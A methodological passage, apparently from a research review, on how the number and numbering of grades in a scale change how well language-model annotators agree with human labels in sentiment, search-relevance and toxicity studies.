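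Personas made agreement with humans worse at every level of detail and produced very little variety. Income had the largest effect of any attribute. On a scale from −2 to +2, high-income personas gave an average grade of −0.04 and low-income personas −0.32. Gender had no measurable effect. In the median case, 98% of agents with the same persona gave a photograph the same grade. The 1,200 agents were therefore much closer to one annotator than to 1,200, and the study's precision depends on the number of photographs (50) rather than the number of labels (59,708).

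Without a persona, the model chose neutral 23–25% of the time, close to the human rate of 21%. It chose the end grades 65–66% of the time, which left about a tenth of its labels for "slightly negative" and "slightly positive" together. People used those two grades about 44% of the time. The model's remaining problem is therefore that it underuses the slight grades, not that it underuses neutral.

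### What the photograph scores can support

The kappas in the table fall and then rise above where they started because the type of kappa changes with the task. The five-grade value of 0.791 is a quadratic kappa, which penalizes errors of one grade only lightly. A model that cannot distinguish degrees of intensity could score that high, so the value does not show that the model is good at ordering the photographs by sentiment.

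Suppose people use five grades equally often, and a model only ever answers "negative" or "positive". It gets every polarity right and splits the neutral items evenly between the two labels. Its macro F1 is 0.23, because the three grades it never uses score zero, but its quadratic kappa is 0.80. The persona runs have similar scores, at 0.309 and 0.791. Da Silva and colleagues' confusion matrices also show no reversals of polarity, which is better evidence for their reading than the kappa.

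The three-class kappa is harder to explain. The two-class versions keep all 50 photographs, so each groups neutral with either positive or negative, and together they cover the cuts on both sides of neutral. As the previous section explained, linear kappa on three classes is an average of the kappas at those two cuts. With the same photographs and labels, it would have to lie between 0.597 and 0.615, but it is 0.448. The no-persona runs have the same problem.

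The versions must therefore differ in something other than merging. Five photographs drop out, but that alone seems unlikely to produce so large a change. How the researchers combined the agents' votes may also matter. If 40% of agents call a scene negative, 30% neutral and 30% positive, "negative" wins a three-class vote, but "not negative" wins a two-class vote 60 to 40. The two-class and three-class results are therefore less directly comparable than the design suggests.

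Leaving out photographs has an uncertain effect on the overall fall. Five of the 50 have no majority label even on three classes, and these are probably hard for any annotator. Another nine have a majority on three classes but not on five grades, often because people agreed on the polarity but split over its strength. Excluding all 14 makes the five-grade test easier in one respect, since only photographs with a clear human grade remain.

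The sample is also very small, at 36 photographs, so each one accounts for nearly three percentage points of raw agreement. The 95% intervals on macro F1 are about ±0.12 for two classes, ±0.11 for three and ±0.09 for five. The drop from two classes to five is still much too large to be sampling error, but a comparison between two prompts with the same number of classes is less reliable.

Stricter filtering raises the scores but does not solve the problem. When the researchers required four of five people to agree, five-grade F1 rose to 0.514 on 16 photographs. When they required all five to agree, it rose to 1.000, but only four photographs were left, all at the ends of the scale. The three-class version also reached 1.000, on 18 photographs, none of them neutral. Da Silva and colleagues warn against treating these scores as evidence of ability.

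A larger test on the same collection supports the warning. In *Multimodal LLMs see sentiment*, Da Silva, Harrison and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini classify every PerceptSent photograph that had a majority label. Its F1 was 61.2% on three classes (4,506 photographs) and 44.5% on five (3,566). On photographs where all five annotators agreed, it was 87.7% (1,680 photographs) and 75.8% (446). The prompt listed only the classes in use, so the three-class scores don't come from merging five-class answers, and the model differs from the one in the earlier test. Still, neither overall score is close to perfect, and F1 fell by about 12 points even on the unanimous photographs, which disagreement between annotators can't explain.

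The fixed-correlation case in the previous section helps estimate how much of the fall in the smaller study any annotator would show, because its two-group F1 of 0.80 almost exactly matches that of the persona runs. With three groups its F1 was 0.65, against 0.59 for the persona runs, and with five it was 0.47, against 0.31. The three-group gap is well within the margin of error, but the five-group gap is not.

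Without personas, two-class kappas of about 0.70 correspond to a correlation of about 0.89, which would give a five-grade F1 of about 0.56, but the model's F1 is 0.43. On either comparison, any annotator of the same quality would show roughly two-thirds of the drop on a finer scale, and the other third is additional. The additional part is probably somewhat larger than this, because the filter removed many borderline photographs that the calculation still includes.

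### Forty-two sets of relevance labels

Far more data is available on search relevance. In 2024, the organisers of the LLMJudge challenge asked research teams to use language models to grade the relevance of 4,423 pairs of search queries and passages from TREC 2023. The grades run from 0 (nothing to do with the query) through 1 (related, but no answer) and 2 (some answer, perhaps unclear or buried) to 3 (the exact answer, in a passage dedicated to it).

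The resulting collection has 42 sets of labels, known as runs. Some came from a single prompt to GPT-4o. Others came from small models that the teams had trained on earlier relevance labels, or from pipelines that asked several questions about each passage and combined the answers. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, compared every run with the grades of TREC's human assessors, on the whole scale and at each of its three cuts. Five of the runs show the range:

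| Run | Four grades | 0 against 1–3 | 0–1 against 2–3 | 0–2 against 3 | Passages given a 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| willia-umbrela1 (GPT-4o) | 0.286 | 0.416 | 0.399 | 0.315 | 249 |
| h2oloo-zeroshot1 (Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned) | 0.282 | 0.409 | 0.390 | 0.308 | 248 |
| TREMA-4prompts (Llama 3 8B) | 0.183 | 0.302 | 0.270 | 0.166 | 432 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct0 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.188 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0 |
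| TREMA-nuggets (GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5) | 0.060 | 0.151 | 0.099 | −0.008 | 359 |

The scores are ordinary kappas. The human assessors gave 377 passages a grade of 3. The first run has the highest four-grade kappa of the 42 runs.

Rahmani and colleagues note that coarser groupings tend to give higher kappas. Compared with kappa on the full four-grade scale, kappa is higher in all 42 runs for the lowest cut and in 40 for the middle cut, but it is lower in 20 for the top cut ("3 or not"). Reducing the scale to two labels does not make the task easier if the remaining distinction is the hardest for the model.

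Two of the runs in the table have a kappa of about zero at the top cut. NISTRetrieval-instruct0 never gave a 3, so every passage gets the same label at that cut and kappa is zero by definition. Its raw agreement is still 91%, because the assessors gave few passages a 3. The run might be able to recognise a perfect passage but have too high a threshold for giving a 3. TREMA-nuggets gave 359 passages a 3, nearly as many as the assessors did, but its choices matched theirs no better than chance.

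Here too, the result depends on the score. Agreement is lower on finer labels when measured by kappa, but higher when measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The best run has an alpha of 0.492 on four grades and 0.413, 0.394 and 0.312 at the three cuts. The four-grade alpha is higher than those at the cuts in 39 of the 42 runs. It evidently penalises distant errors more than near ones, since a version that ignored distance would be close to the ordinary kappa of 0.286.

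Linear kappa avoids most of this confusion and can be calculated from the published kappas and label counts. For the best run it is about 0.40, close to the kappas of 0.416 and 0.399 at the lower two cuts. So the drop to 0.286 occurs mostly because ordinary kappa counts an error between adjacent labels as heavily as any other error.

### Fixed correlation with uneven grades

The fixed-correlation comparison is less exact for relevance than for the invented scale, which had groups of equal size. The assessors gave the four grades to 45%, 28%, 18% and 9% of the passages. With frequencies this uneven, the same skill results in a lower kappa at the top cut than at the bottom one.

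The model in the best run is about equally good at all three cuts, even though its kappa falls from 0.416 to 0.315 across them. Assuming an underlying normal distribution, and allowing for how often the model and the assessors used each grade, the kappas imply correlations of about 0.62, 0.64 and 0.64. A correlation of 0.63 throughout would give a four-grade kappa of about 0.26, slightly below the actual 0.286, so there is no extra fall to explain at four grades.

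Differences of a few hundredths mean little in this kind of calculation. The top cut depends on few passages, since the model and the assessors both gave a 3 to only 113 of the 4,423. The pool is also a mixture of passages that search systems retrieved, many of them irrelevant, and their relevance may not follow a normal curve. And because the calculation takes the model's label frequencies as given, it doesn't penalize a badly placed threshold, so a run that gives too many 2s may do well on this test and still be a poor source of fine labels.

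Even so, the test can pick out a real weakness. Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBlender*, give full confusion matrices for two of the runs. One is a GPT-4o run whose correlations come out at about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, with no sign of special trouble at the top. The other is TREMA-4prompts, which had Llama 3 8B rate each passage on exactness, coverage, topic and context before choosing a grade:

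| Human grade | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 783 | 409 | 692 | 121 |
| 1 | 191 | 244 | 682 | 116 |
| 2 | 43 | 72 | 596 | 97 |
| 3 | 10 | 26 | 243 | 98 |

For this run the correlations are about 0.56, 0.59 and 0.38. The matrix shows why the last is so low. The model gave half of all passages a 2, and its 3s were hardly more reliable than its 2s. The assessors gave a 2 or higher to 38% of the passages it graded 2 and 45% of those it graded 3. The model gave more 3s to passages the assessors considered irrelevant (121) than to perfect ones (98). Its grades do carry information about relevance, since it gave a 0 to only 10 of the 377 perfect passages, but the difference between a 2 and a 3 carries almost none of it.

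### UMBRELA and smaller models

The GPT-4o run at the top of the LLMJudge table used UMBRELA, which Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built as an open-source version of the Bing relevance labeller that Thomas and colleagues had described. The prompt defines the four grades and tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches and how trustworthy the passage is. Their paper, *UMBRELA*, reports kappa for GPT-4o on five years of TREC passages, both for the four separate grades and for grades 0–1 grouped against 2–3.

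| TREC year | Four grades | Two classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.361 | 0.499 |
| 2020 | 0.351 | 0.450 |
| 2021 | 0.373 | 0.492 |
| 2022 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| 2023 | 0.308 | 0.418 |

The gap is between 0.09 and 0.14 every year, so it is stable across sets of queries. GPT-4o matched about 75% of the assessors' 0s, 50% of their 1s, 30% of their 2s and 45% of their 3s. Some of the drop in agreement on the middle grades is expected, as in the fixed-correlation case, and 0 is also by far the most common grade.

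Some of the disagreements were due to human error. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave a top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it a 0, which Upadhyay and colleagues thought was the better label, and that seems right.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, repeated the experiment with the same prompt and four other models. The table shows their kappas for TREC 2019. The last column is a rough estimate of the four-grade kappa implied by the two-class kappa, assuming a fixed correlation and a model that uses each grade as often as the assessors did.

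| Model | Two classes | Four grades | Four grades, expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.361 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.518 | 0.360 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.244 | 0.108 | 0.16 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.292 | 0.050 | 0.19 |

With finer labels, the two strongest models lose about as much agreement with humans as expected from the arithmetic. The smaller models lose more, and FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, loses nearly all of its agreement. FLAN-T5-large beats Llama 3 8B with two classes but does less than half as well with four, so the better choice between them depends on how fine the labels need to be.

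Farzi and Dietz also found that larger models have a smaller gap between the two scores, and infer that size particularly helps with fine judgements. The expected column supports this inference. They explain the generally higher two-class kappa by saying that chance agreement is more likely with two classes, but this can't be right as it stands, because kappa already subtracts chance agreement.

It is less clear why the smaller models fall short of the expected kappa. They may be unable to tell a 2 from a 3, or they may tell them apart but use the grades in very different proportions from the assessors. Kappas at a single cut and on the whole scale don't distinguish these cases, but the full confusion matrix would, as it did for TREMA-4prompts.

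These models are now old. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reached four-grade kappas of 0.41 on TREC 2019 and 0.39 on TREC 2020 when it judged passages against the original queries. GPT-4o reached 0.36 and 0.35. Agreement on fine labels has improved, but the study again found it to be lower than agreement on two classes. Even as models improve, this will probably remain true of any annotator that makes some errors.

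### Exceptions and small gains

Merging labels doesn't always improve agreement. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) had a language model write rules for each relevance grade and then used Llama models to apply them. It scored the labels at the same three cuts as LLMJudge, on three relevance datasets and two datasets about whether a search result was useful to the searcher.

| Dataset | Four grades | 0 against 1–3 | 0–1 against 2–3 | 0–2 against 3 |
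| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC 2019, relevance | 0.251 | 0.382 | 0.456 | 0.274 |
| TREC 2020, relevance | 0.219 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.315 |
| LLMJudge, relevance | 0.197 | 0.321 | 0.386 | 0.238 |
| THUIR, usefulness | 0.262 | 0.352 | 0.434 | 0.389 |
| QRef, usefulness | 0.119 | 0.079 | 0.245 | 0.220 |

On QRef, merging the top three grades lowers kappa from 0.119 to 0.079, a real example of the kappa-lowering mergers that Warrens described. This merger leaves only the distinction between useless and slightly useful results, which the model was bad at making. Dewan and colleagues attribute the low QRef scores to noisier labels. That may be part of the reason, but noise spread evenly over the scale wouldn't make one cut so much worse than the other two. A researcher who had tried only this cut would have concluded that the model did worse on two classes than on four.

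Merging fine labels can also bring only small gains when those labels weren't causing many errors. *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026) used a group of language models to answer four questions about organisations and leisure activities mentioned in interviews with displaced Karelians. The researchers then merged labels for three of the four questions, for example combining "small group" and "large group" into "social". Overall F1 rose only from 73.7% to 76.8%, and F1 on group size from 85.0% to 87.7%. Merging can remove only confusions between the merged labels, and the models hadn't made many of those, at least on group size.

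## Experiments that change the scale the model is asked to use

Prompting a model separately for each scale can change its answers as well as its measured agreement with humans, whereas merging labels afterwards leaves the answers unchanged. For example, a model might call a passage relevant when offered only yes or no, then give the same passage a 1 on a scale of 0 to 3, which usually counts as not relevant in TREC's passage data.

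The gap between a model's scores on a two-class prompt and a four-grade prompt has two parts, which researchers can separate by merging the four-grade answers into two classes and scoring them again. Any difference between the four-grade score and the merged score comes from the scoring, and any difference between the merged score and the two-class prompt's score comes from the question. Few experiments report all three scores, so it is hard to say whether models do better when the question itself is coarse.

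### Overrating of search passages

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu and colleagues had four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters judge TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. Each model answered a binary prompt ("relevant" or "non-relevant") and a four-grade prompt, both adapted from UMBRELA. For the binary comparison, human grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant. These are the results for 2019:

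| Model | Kappa, binary | Kappa, four grades | Overrated, binary | Overrated, four grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.421 | 0.215 | 20.6% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.369 | 0.150 | 21.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.304 | 0.163 | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.107 | 37.8% | 61.8% |

Kappa falls by about half or more for every model. The fixed-correlation estimate in the previous section predicts a kappa of about 0.28 on four grades for an annotator with Qwen's binary kappa, so the change of scale alone would account for about two-thirds of Qwen's fall.

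Most of the errors were overratings. Qwen graded 47.0% of the passages too high and 10.3% too low. Most overratings were small. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2, but rarely the top grade. If underratings were typically off by one grade, the published averages imply that overratings were off by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 grades, depending on the model and year.

Merging the four-grade answers gave less overrating than the binary prompt did, but it may also have missed relevant passages more often. Yu and colleagues don't report kappa for the merged labels.

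One likely reason for the difference is that the binary prompt doesn't tell the model which grades count as relevant. An ordinary reader might well call a grade 1 passage relevant, but it is scored as not relevant. About 17% of the passages in each year have a human grade of 1. A model that called all of them relevant would have an overrating rate of about 17% from these passages alone, and three of the four models had rates of only 19–22% on the 2019 passages. The four-grade prompt gives the model a separate grade for these passages.

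The models' confidence barely distinguished correct grades from wrong ones. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might produce next, and Yu and colleagues used these probabilities to measure each model's confidence in the grade it chose. On the 2019 passages, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly put a passage in the relevant half of the scale and 0.976 when it wrongly put one there. Gemma was slightly more confident when wrong. A researcher who sent only the low-confidence labels to a human would therefore miss most of the overrating.

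To find out what drives high grades, the researchers added one sentence to the start of passages that both the humans and the models had judged irrelevant. When that sentence was the search query itself, the passage often received a top grade, and Gemma gave one to most of these passages. A sentence that answered the query in different words usually produced a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues interpret these grades as a failure to recognise relevance, but TREC's definitions assign a 2 to an answer buried in irrelevant text, so some of them were right. The top grades for passages with the pasted query are much harder to defend, because those passages still contain no answer.

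### Binary, graded and pairwise prompts

Yu and colleagues used one prompt for each scale, so their results might depend on the wording. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, collected prompts from 15 researchers and 15 language models. Each researcher and model wrote a binary prompt, a four-grade prompt and a pairwise prompt for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After discarding unusable prompts, they tested those from the remaining 12 researchers and 12 models on TREC passages from 2020 and 2021.

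| Judge | Prompts written by | Binary kappa | Four-grade kappa | Pairwise agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.434 | 0.215 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | People | 0.270 | 0.215 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Models | 0.303 | 0.033 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | People | 0.167 | 0.102 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.405 | 0.008 | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | People | 0.243 | 0.004 | 44% |

The last column is the percentage of pairs for which the judge preferred the passage with the higher human grade in both prompt orders, not a kappa. Flipping a coin for each order would give 25%.

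With model-written prompts, GPT-4o's kappa falls by half, from 0.434 on the binary scale to 0.215 on the four-grade scale, much as Qwen's did. For GPT-4o, the researchers sampled up to ten passages per query at each human grade, so the four grades were about equally common. With equal groups and a fixed correlation, a binary kappa of 0.434 would correspond to a four-grade kappa of about 0.26, so most of the fall is a mathematical effect of using more grades.

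With the human-written prompts, GPT-4o did nearly as well on four grades as on two. Its four-grade kappa was the same whoever wrote the prompt, but its binary kappa was much lower with the human prompts and varied a great deal between them. The standard deviation was about 0.31 around a mean of 0.27, so some of these prompts probably did no better than chance. Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that graded judgements are the most sensitive to wording, but with human-written prompts, binary scores varied more than four-grade scores for all three judges. The hidden cutoff for "relevant" may again be part of the reason, since each writer had to decide how to explain the word, while more of the four-grade scale's meaning was already specified.

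Mistral's near-zero kappas on four grades don't necessarily show the best the model can do. With the UMBRELA-based prompt, Yu and colleagues got a kappa of 0.140 from a Mistral model of the same size on the 2020 passages, which is still poor but clearly better than chance.

Pairwise prompts avoid thresholds because the judge never has to decide how good a passage must be to get a 2. A companion study, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025), compared how well GPT-4o's answers reproduced the human order of passages on three years of TREC data and a set of Yahoo questions. When one of the best passages for a query was paired with an irrelevant one, pairwise prompts agreed with the human order on 91% of pairs, compared with 79% for UMBRELA grades. Pairwise prompts agreed on 71% of the harder pairs, in which both passages had some relevance but one had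 a higher grade. Binary labels gave both passages the same label in 77% of these harder pairs, mostly because a correct binary label can't separate two relevant passages.

Small models have more trouble with comparisons. When Yu and colleagues showed their four models each pair of passages in both orders, the models contradicted themselves on 24–45% of pairs, usually with high confidence both times. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time. The researchers treat a contradiction as a tie, but a preference for whichever passage comes first would also produce contradictions.

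Pairwise answers put passages in order but don't show how many are relevant, so a researcher who needs counts still has to choose a cutoff. They also require more model calls, because each passage takes part in several comparisons and each comparison runs twice.

### The same scale with different numbers

Changing the number of grades usually changes the numbers in the prompt as well. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the effect of these numbers by having six models and 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They took 25 items from each of six existing benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

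Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could express the same judgement as 3.7, 7.4 or 74, depending on the scale. The experiment therefore tests the effect of numeric range more than that of resolution. If people and models stretched one internal score to fit the range, changing the scale would make no difference.

It did make some difference. The absolute-agreement ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. A range of 0–5 isn't always best, however:

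| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Each row has only 25 items, so an ICC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3. The results for the three scales on MT-Bench, for example, are too close to rank. The pooled figures have margins of roughly 0.05, but even there the advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to matter much.

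The dip at 0–10 may come as much from the human raters as from the models. The raters scored the items again on each scale, so the scores the models were compared with changed along with the prompt. Reliability among the six men was 0.836 on 0–10, compared with about 0.90 on the other two scales, while reliability among the six women barely changed. The models were at least as consistent with one another on 0–10 as on the other scales. A different group of 12 raters might not produce the dip.

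The ICC can be low even when errors are small. On the 0–5 scale, MT-Bench had the lowest ICC of the six benchmarks but also the smallest average gap between human and model scores, at 8.5% of the range. Its ICC is low because the chatbot answers differ little in quality.

Li and colleagues also measured how consistent each model was with itself, which is more useful for comparing studies. After they rescaled each model's three scores for an item to a common range, the average ICC across scales was about 0.95 for toxicity and moral choices but only about 0.74 for chatbot answers, where Mistral 7B's was 0.479. So when studies rate open-ended quality, a 4 out of 5 in one and an 80 out of 100 in another may not mean the same thing, even if both used the same model.

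### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied the scale more systematically. Their 16 designs differed in whether they used whole numbers or decimals, whether the range was 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and whether the scale started at 0, started at 1 or was centred on zero. Five models released in 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

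The researchers rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and divided that range into equal low, middle and high thirds. They then compared pairs of designs that differed in only one choice. Changing that choice moved the average score by about 0.1 and put 18–20% of texts in a different third.

The share of texts that changed category varied widely around that average: 8–10% for sentiment, 13–15% for political leaning and 29–40% for toxicity. The choice of scale is a modest problem for a researcher sorting reviews into positive and negative, but it can change the main result of a study of toxicity.

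Rounding would move some texts to a different third of the scale even if the model's underlying judgement never changed. For example, a score of 0.30 falls in the lowest third when decimals are allowed, but with three whole-number grades the nearest available value is 0.5, which is in the middle third. If texts were spread evenly over the scale, rounding to three grades would move about 17% of them. Rounding can't explain the results for longer scales. With 21 points, it would move fewer than 2% of texts, but switching between decimals and whole numbers still moved at least 18%. Random variation between runs may account for part of that, since the three open models ran with a setting that lets their answers vary.

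Using negative numbers in the toxicity scale had the largest effect. With decimal scales, the models put 47–52% of comments in the highest third when the scale was centred on zero and 12–22% when it wasn't. Jo and colleagues think the models treated zero as "not toxic", although it was the middle of the scale. A harmless comment scored zero then looks moderately toxic after conversion. We can't tell from the human labels which version is better, because they record how many people called a comment toxic, not how toxic they thought it was.

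Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same problem with ten other combinations of model and settings, mostly using larger models. On a scale of −3 to 3, their judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale. Among the other scales, changing the numbers moved toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. People react to negative numbers too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. The problem is easy to avoid by starting toxicity scales at zero.

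The two studies tested different kinds of detailed instructions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Jo and colleagues added rubrics that divided each concept into parts, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, but did little more to tie the concept to the numbers. These rubrics changed the models' sensitivity to the scale by less than one percentage point. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts reduced the overrating on the −3 to 3 scale and generally improved agreement on toxicity. Their longest prompts described what each number meant and gave scored examples. If the trouble lies in turning a judgement into a number, only instructions that explain the numbers address it.

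Smaller details of the scale can also change a model's scores, even when the number of grades stays the same. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that older Llama and Qwen models gave summaries different scores when the range shifted, for example to 2–4. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also changed when the prompt listed the grades in a different order or named them with letters or Roman numerals.

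### Whether coarser scales give better answers

If models were simply bad at fine distinctions, their answers should improve when the scale gets coarser. On several measures they get worse.

For film reviews, Jo and colleagues measured how well the models' scores reproduced the order of the average human ratings. The rank correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 across all designs, and three-point whole-number scales did worst, at 0.87–0.90. This counts against a simple rule that coarser scales are better, but it is not evidence that the models judged the reviews less well, because hundreds of reviews must share each of the three grades, and ties limit the correlation. Given how often the models used each grade, even a perfect sorting would reach only about 0.90 to 0.94, so the models were already close to the maximum.

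Political leaning gives the opposite result. On whole-number scales, average macro F1 fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. Jo and colleagues scored these answers by dividing each scale into equal thirds. On a three-point scale, a model that detects any leaning must answer left or right. On a 21-point scale, it can answer −3, which the prompt describes as a leaning to the left but which falls in the middle third. Some of the fall may come from this scoring method. Counting every negative answer as left and every positive answer as right would have tested this. The reference labels are also weak because they record the leaning of the news outlet rather than the sentence.

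Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that language models made smaller errors when asked to use finer scales. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and the researchers compared the scores with averages of 10 to 15 human ratings on a 1–7 scale. The table gives the average error in points on that scale.

| Scale in the prompt | Sentiment | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
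| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Rounding again explains most of the difference. An average of ten ratings can be 4.4, but a judge limited to whole numbers must answer 4 or 5. If errors on the 0–100 scale followed a normal distribution, rounding to seven grades would raise them from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity, close to the actual errors of 0.41 and 0.61 on the 1–7 scale. So the judges seem to have made much the same judgements on both scales, with less rounding on the finer one. Only the extra toxicity error on the −3 to 3 scale looks like a real change in behaviour.

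The choice of scale can also change which model looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. The models were close together, so small changes could reorder them, but the best model on one scale may not be the best on another.

Finer scales help most when the goal is to rank items. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score the top 100 search results for each query on scales of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 points, then sorted the results by score. They measured the quality of the top ten with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant results come first. Averaged over ten public datasets, it was 0.527 with two points, 0.558 with three, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. Most of the gain comes from adding the third point, and the ranking doesn't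 improve beyond seven. On one dataset, which asks for arguments on controversial topics, more points made the ranking steadily worse. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general definition of relevance didn't fit that task.

These gains are compatible with the low four-grade kappas in the relevance studies, because sorting depends only on the order of the grades, not on exact agreement. A researcher who wants to rank items should therefore ask for more grades than one who wants to count the items in each grade.

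### Asking for coarse labels or merging fine ones

A researcher who needs only two classes can ask the model for them directly, or ask for four or five grades and merge them into two. Yu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods favours merging, at least for reducing overrating, but it covers one task, one family of prompts and four small models.

An indirect comparison also suggests that asking for four grades and merging them produces better agreement than asking for a binary label. GPT-4o's merged UMBRELA grades had higher kappas on TREC 2020 and 2021 than Arabzadeh and Clarke's binary prompts averaged on samples from the same two years, regardless of who wrote the binary prompts. Those samples had a more even balance of relevant and irrelevant passages, which should, if anything, have raised the binary prompts' kappas. But UMBRELA is a better prompt than most, so part of its advantage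 may come from careful wording rather than the four grades.

Fine labels also have practical advantages. Asking for four grades takes about as much compute as asking for two, and a researcher can later merge four grades into two but can't split two into four. Fine labels also show where the errors are. If a model gives too many 1s to irrelevant passages, raising the cutoff for relevance from 1 to 2 fixes the problem without another run.

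The researcher should still choose where to divide the scale before comparing final scores, taking particular care with middle labels. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested models that judge how well other models use software tools, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its two-class version converted every 0.5 into whichever verdict was correct, so the models that gave 0.5 most often gained the most. The judges' ranking under this rule had almost no relation to their original ranking (correlation 0.03). If the rule had converted every 0.5 to the same verdict, a judge that hedged could at least have been marked wrong.

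Asking the model for the coarse label directly makes more sense when the coarse distinction has its own clear definition. For example, a four-point scale doesn't make it easier to decide whether a tweet discusses content moderation. Asking directly also makes more sense when the coarse category isn't just a group of neighbouring fine ones. Researchers who ask directly should state in the prompt how to label borderline cases. For TREC passages, the prompt should specify that a passage that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer is not relevant.

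A third option is to ask in stages. *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (2025) first asks whether a passage is relevant, then uses a second prompt to choose among three levels of relevance. A cheap model can handle the first question, which saves money when most passages are irrelevant. However, if the first prompt rejects a relevant passage, the second can't correct the error.

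For ordered labels, the better default is to ask the model for a few well-defined grades and merge them at a cutoff chosen in advance, but the evidence for this is thin. No published test on current models yet reports kappa for both the direct question and the merged grades on the same items. A researcher with a few hundred human labels can run that test before labelling the rest, since it takes only one extra prompt per item.

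## Which unordered categories models confuse

Emotions, topics and kinds of harm have no order, so neither weighted kappa nor the fixed-correlation estimate works for them. Some wrong labels are still closer to the correct one than others. A hierarchy can define closeness, for example by grouping gratitude and relief under positive emotions. Two labels may also be close if annotators mix them up unusually often.

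### A category that absorbs its neighbours

This invented matrix covers 100 social media posts. Each post is either safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones are harassment, hate speech or threats.

| Human label | Model: safe | Model: harassment | Model: hate speech | Model: threat | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Harassment | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
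| Threat | 1 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 39 | 9 | 12 | 100 |

The model uses "harassment" 39 times, almost twice as often as the human. Its recall for harassment is 0.90, but its precision is only 0.46. All nine of its hate speech labels are right, but it misses 11 of the 20 hate speech cases and labels ten of those as harassment. It also labels a third of the threats as harassment.

In absorption, the model labels hate speech as harassment but never labels harassment as hate speech. If it confused the two equally often in both directions, its totals could still match the human's. Two-way confusion is therefore fairly safe, and absorption is not, for a researcher who only wants to know how common each kind of post is.

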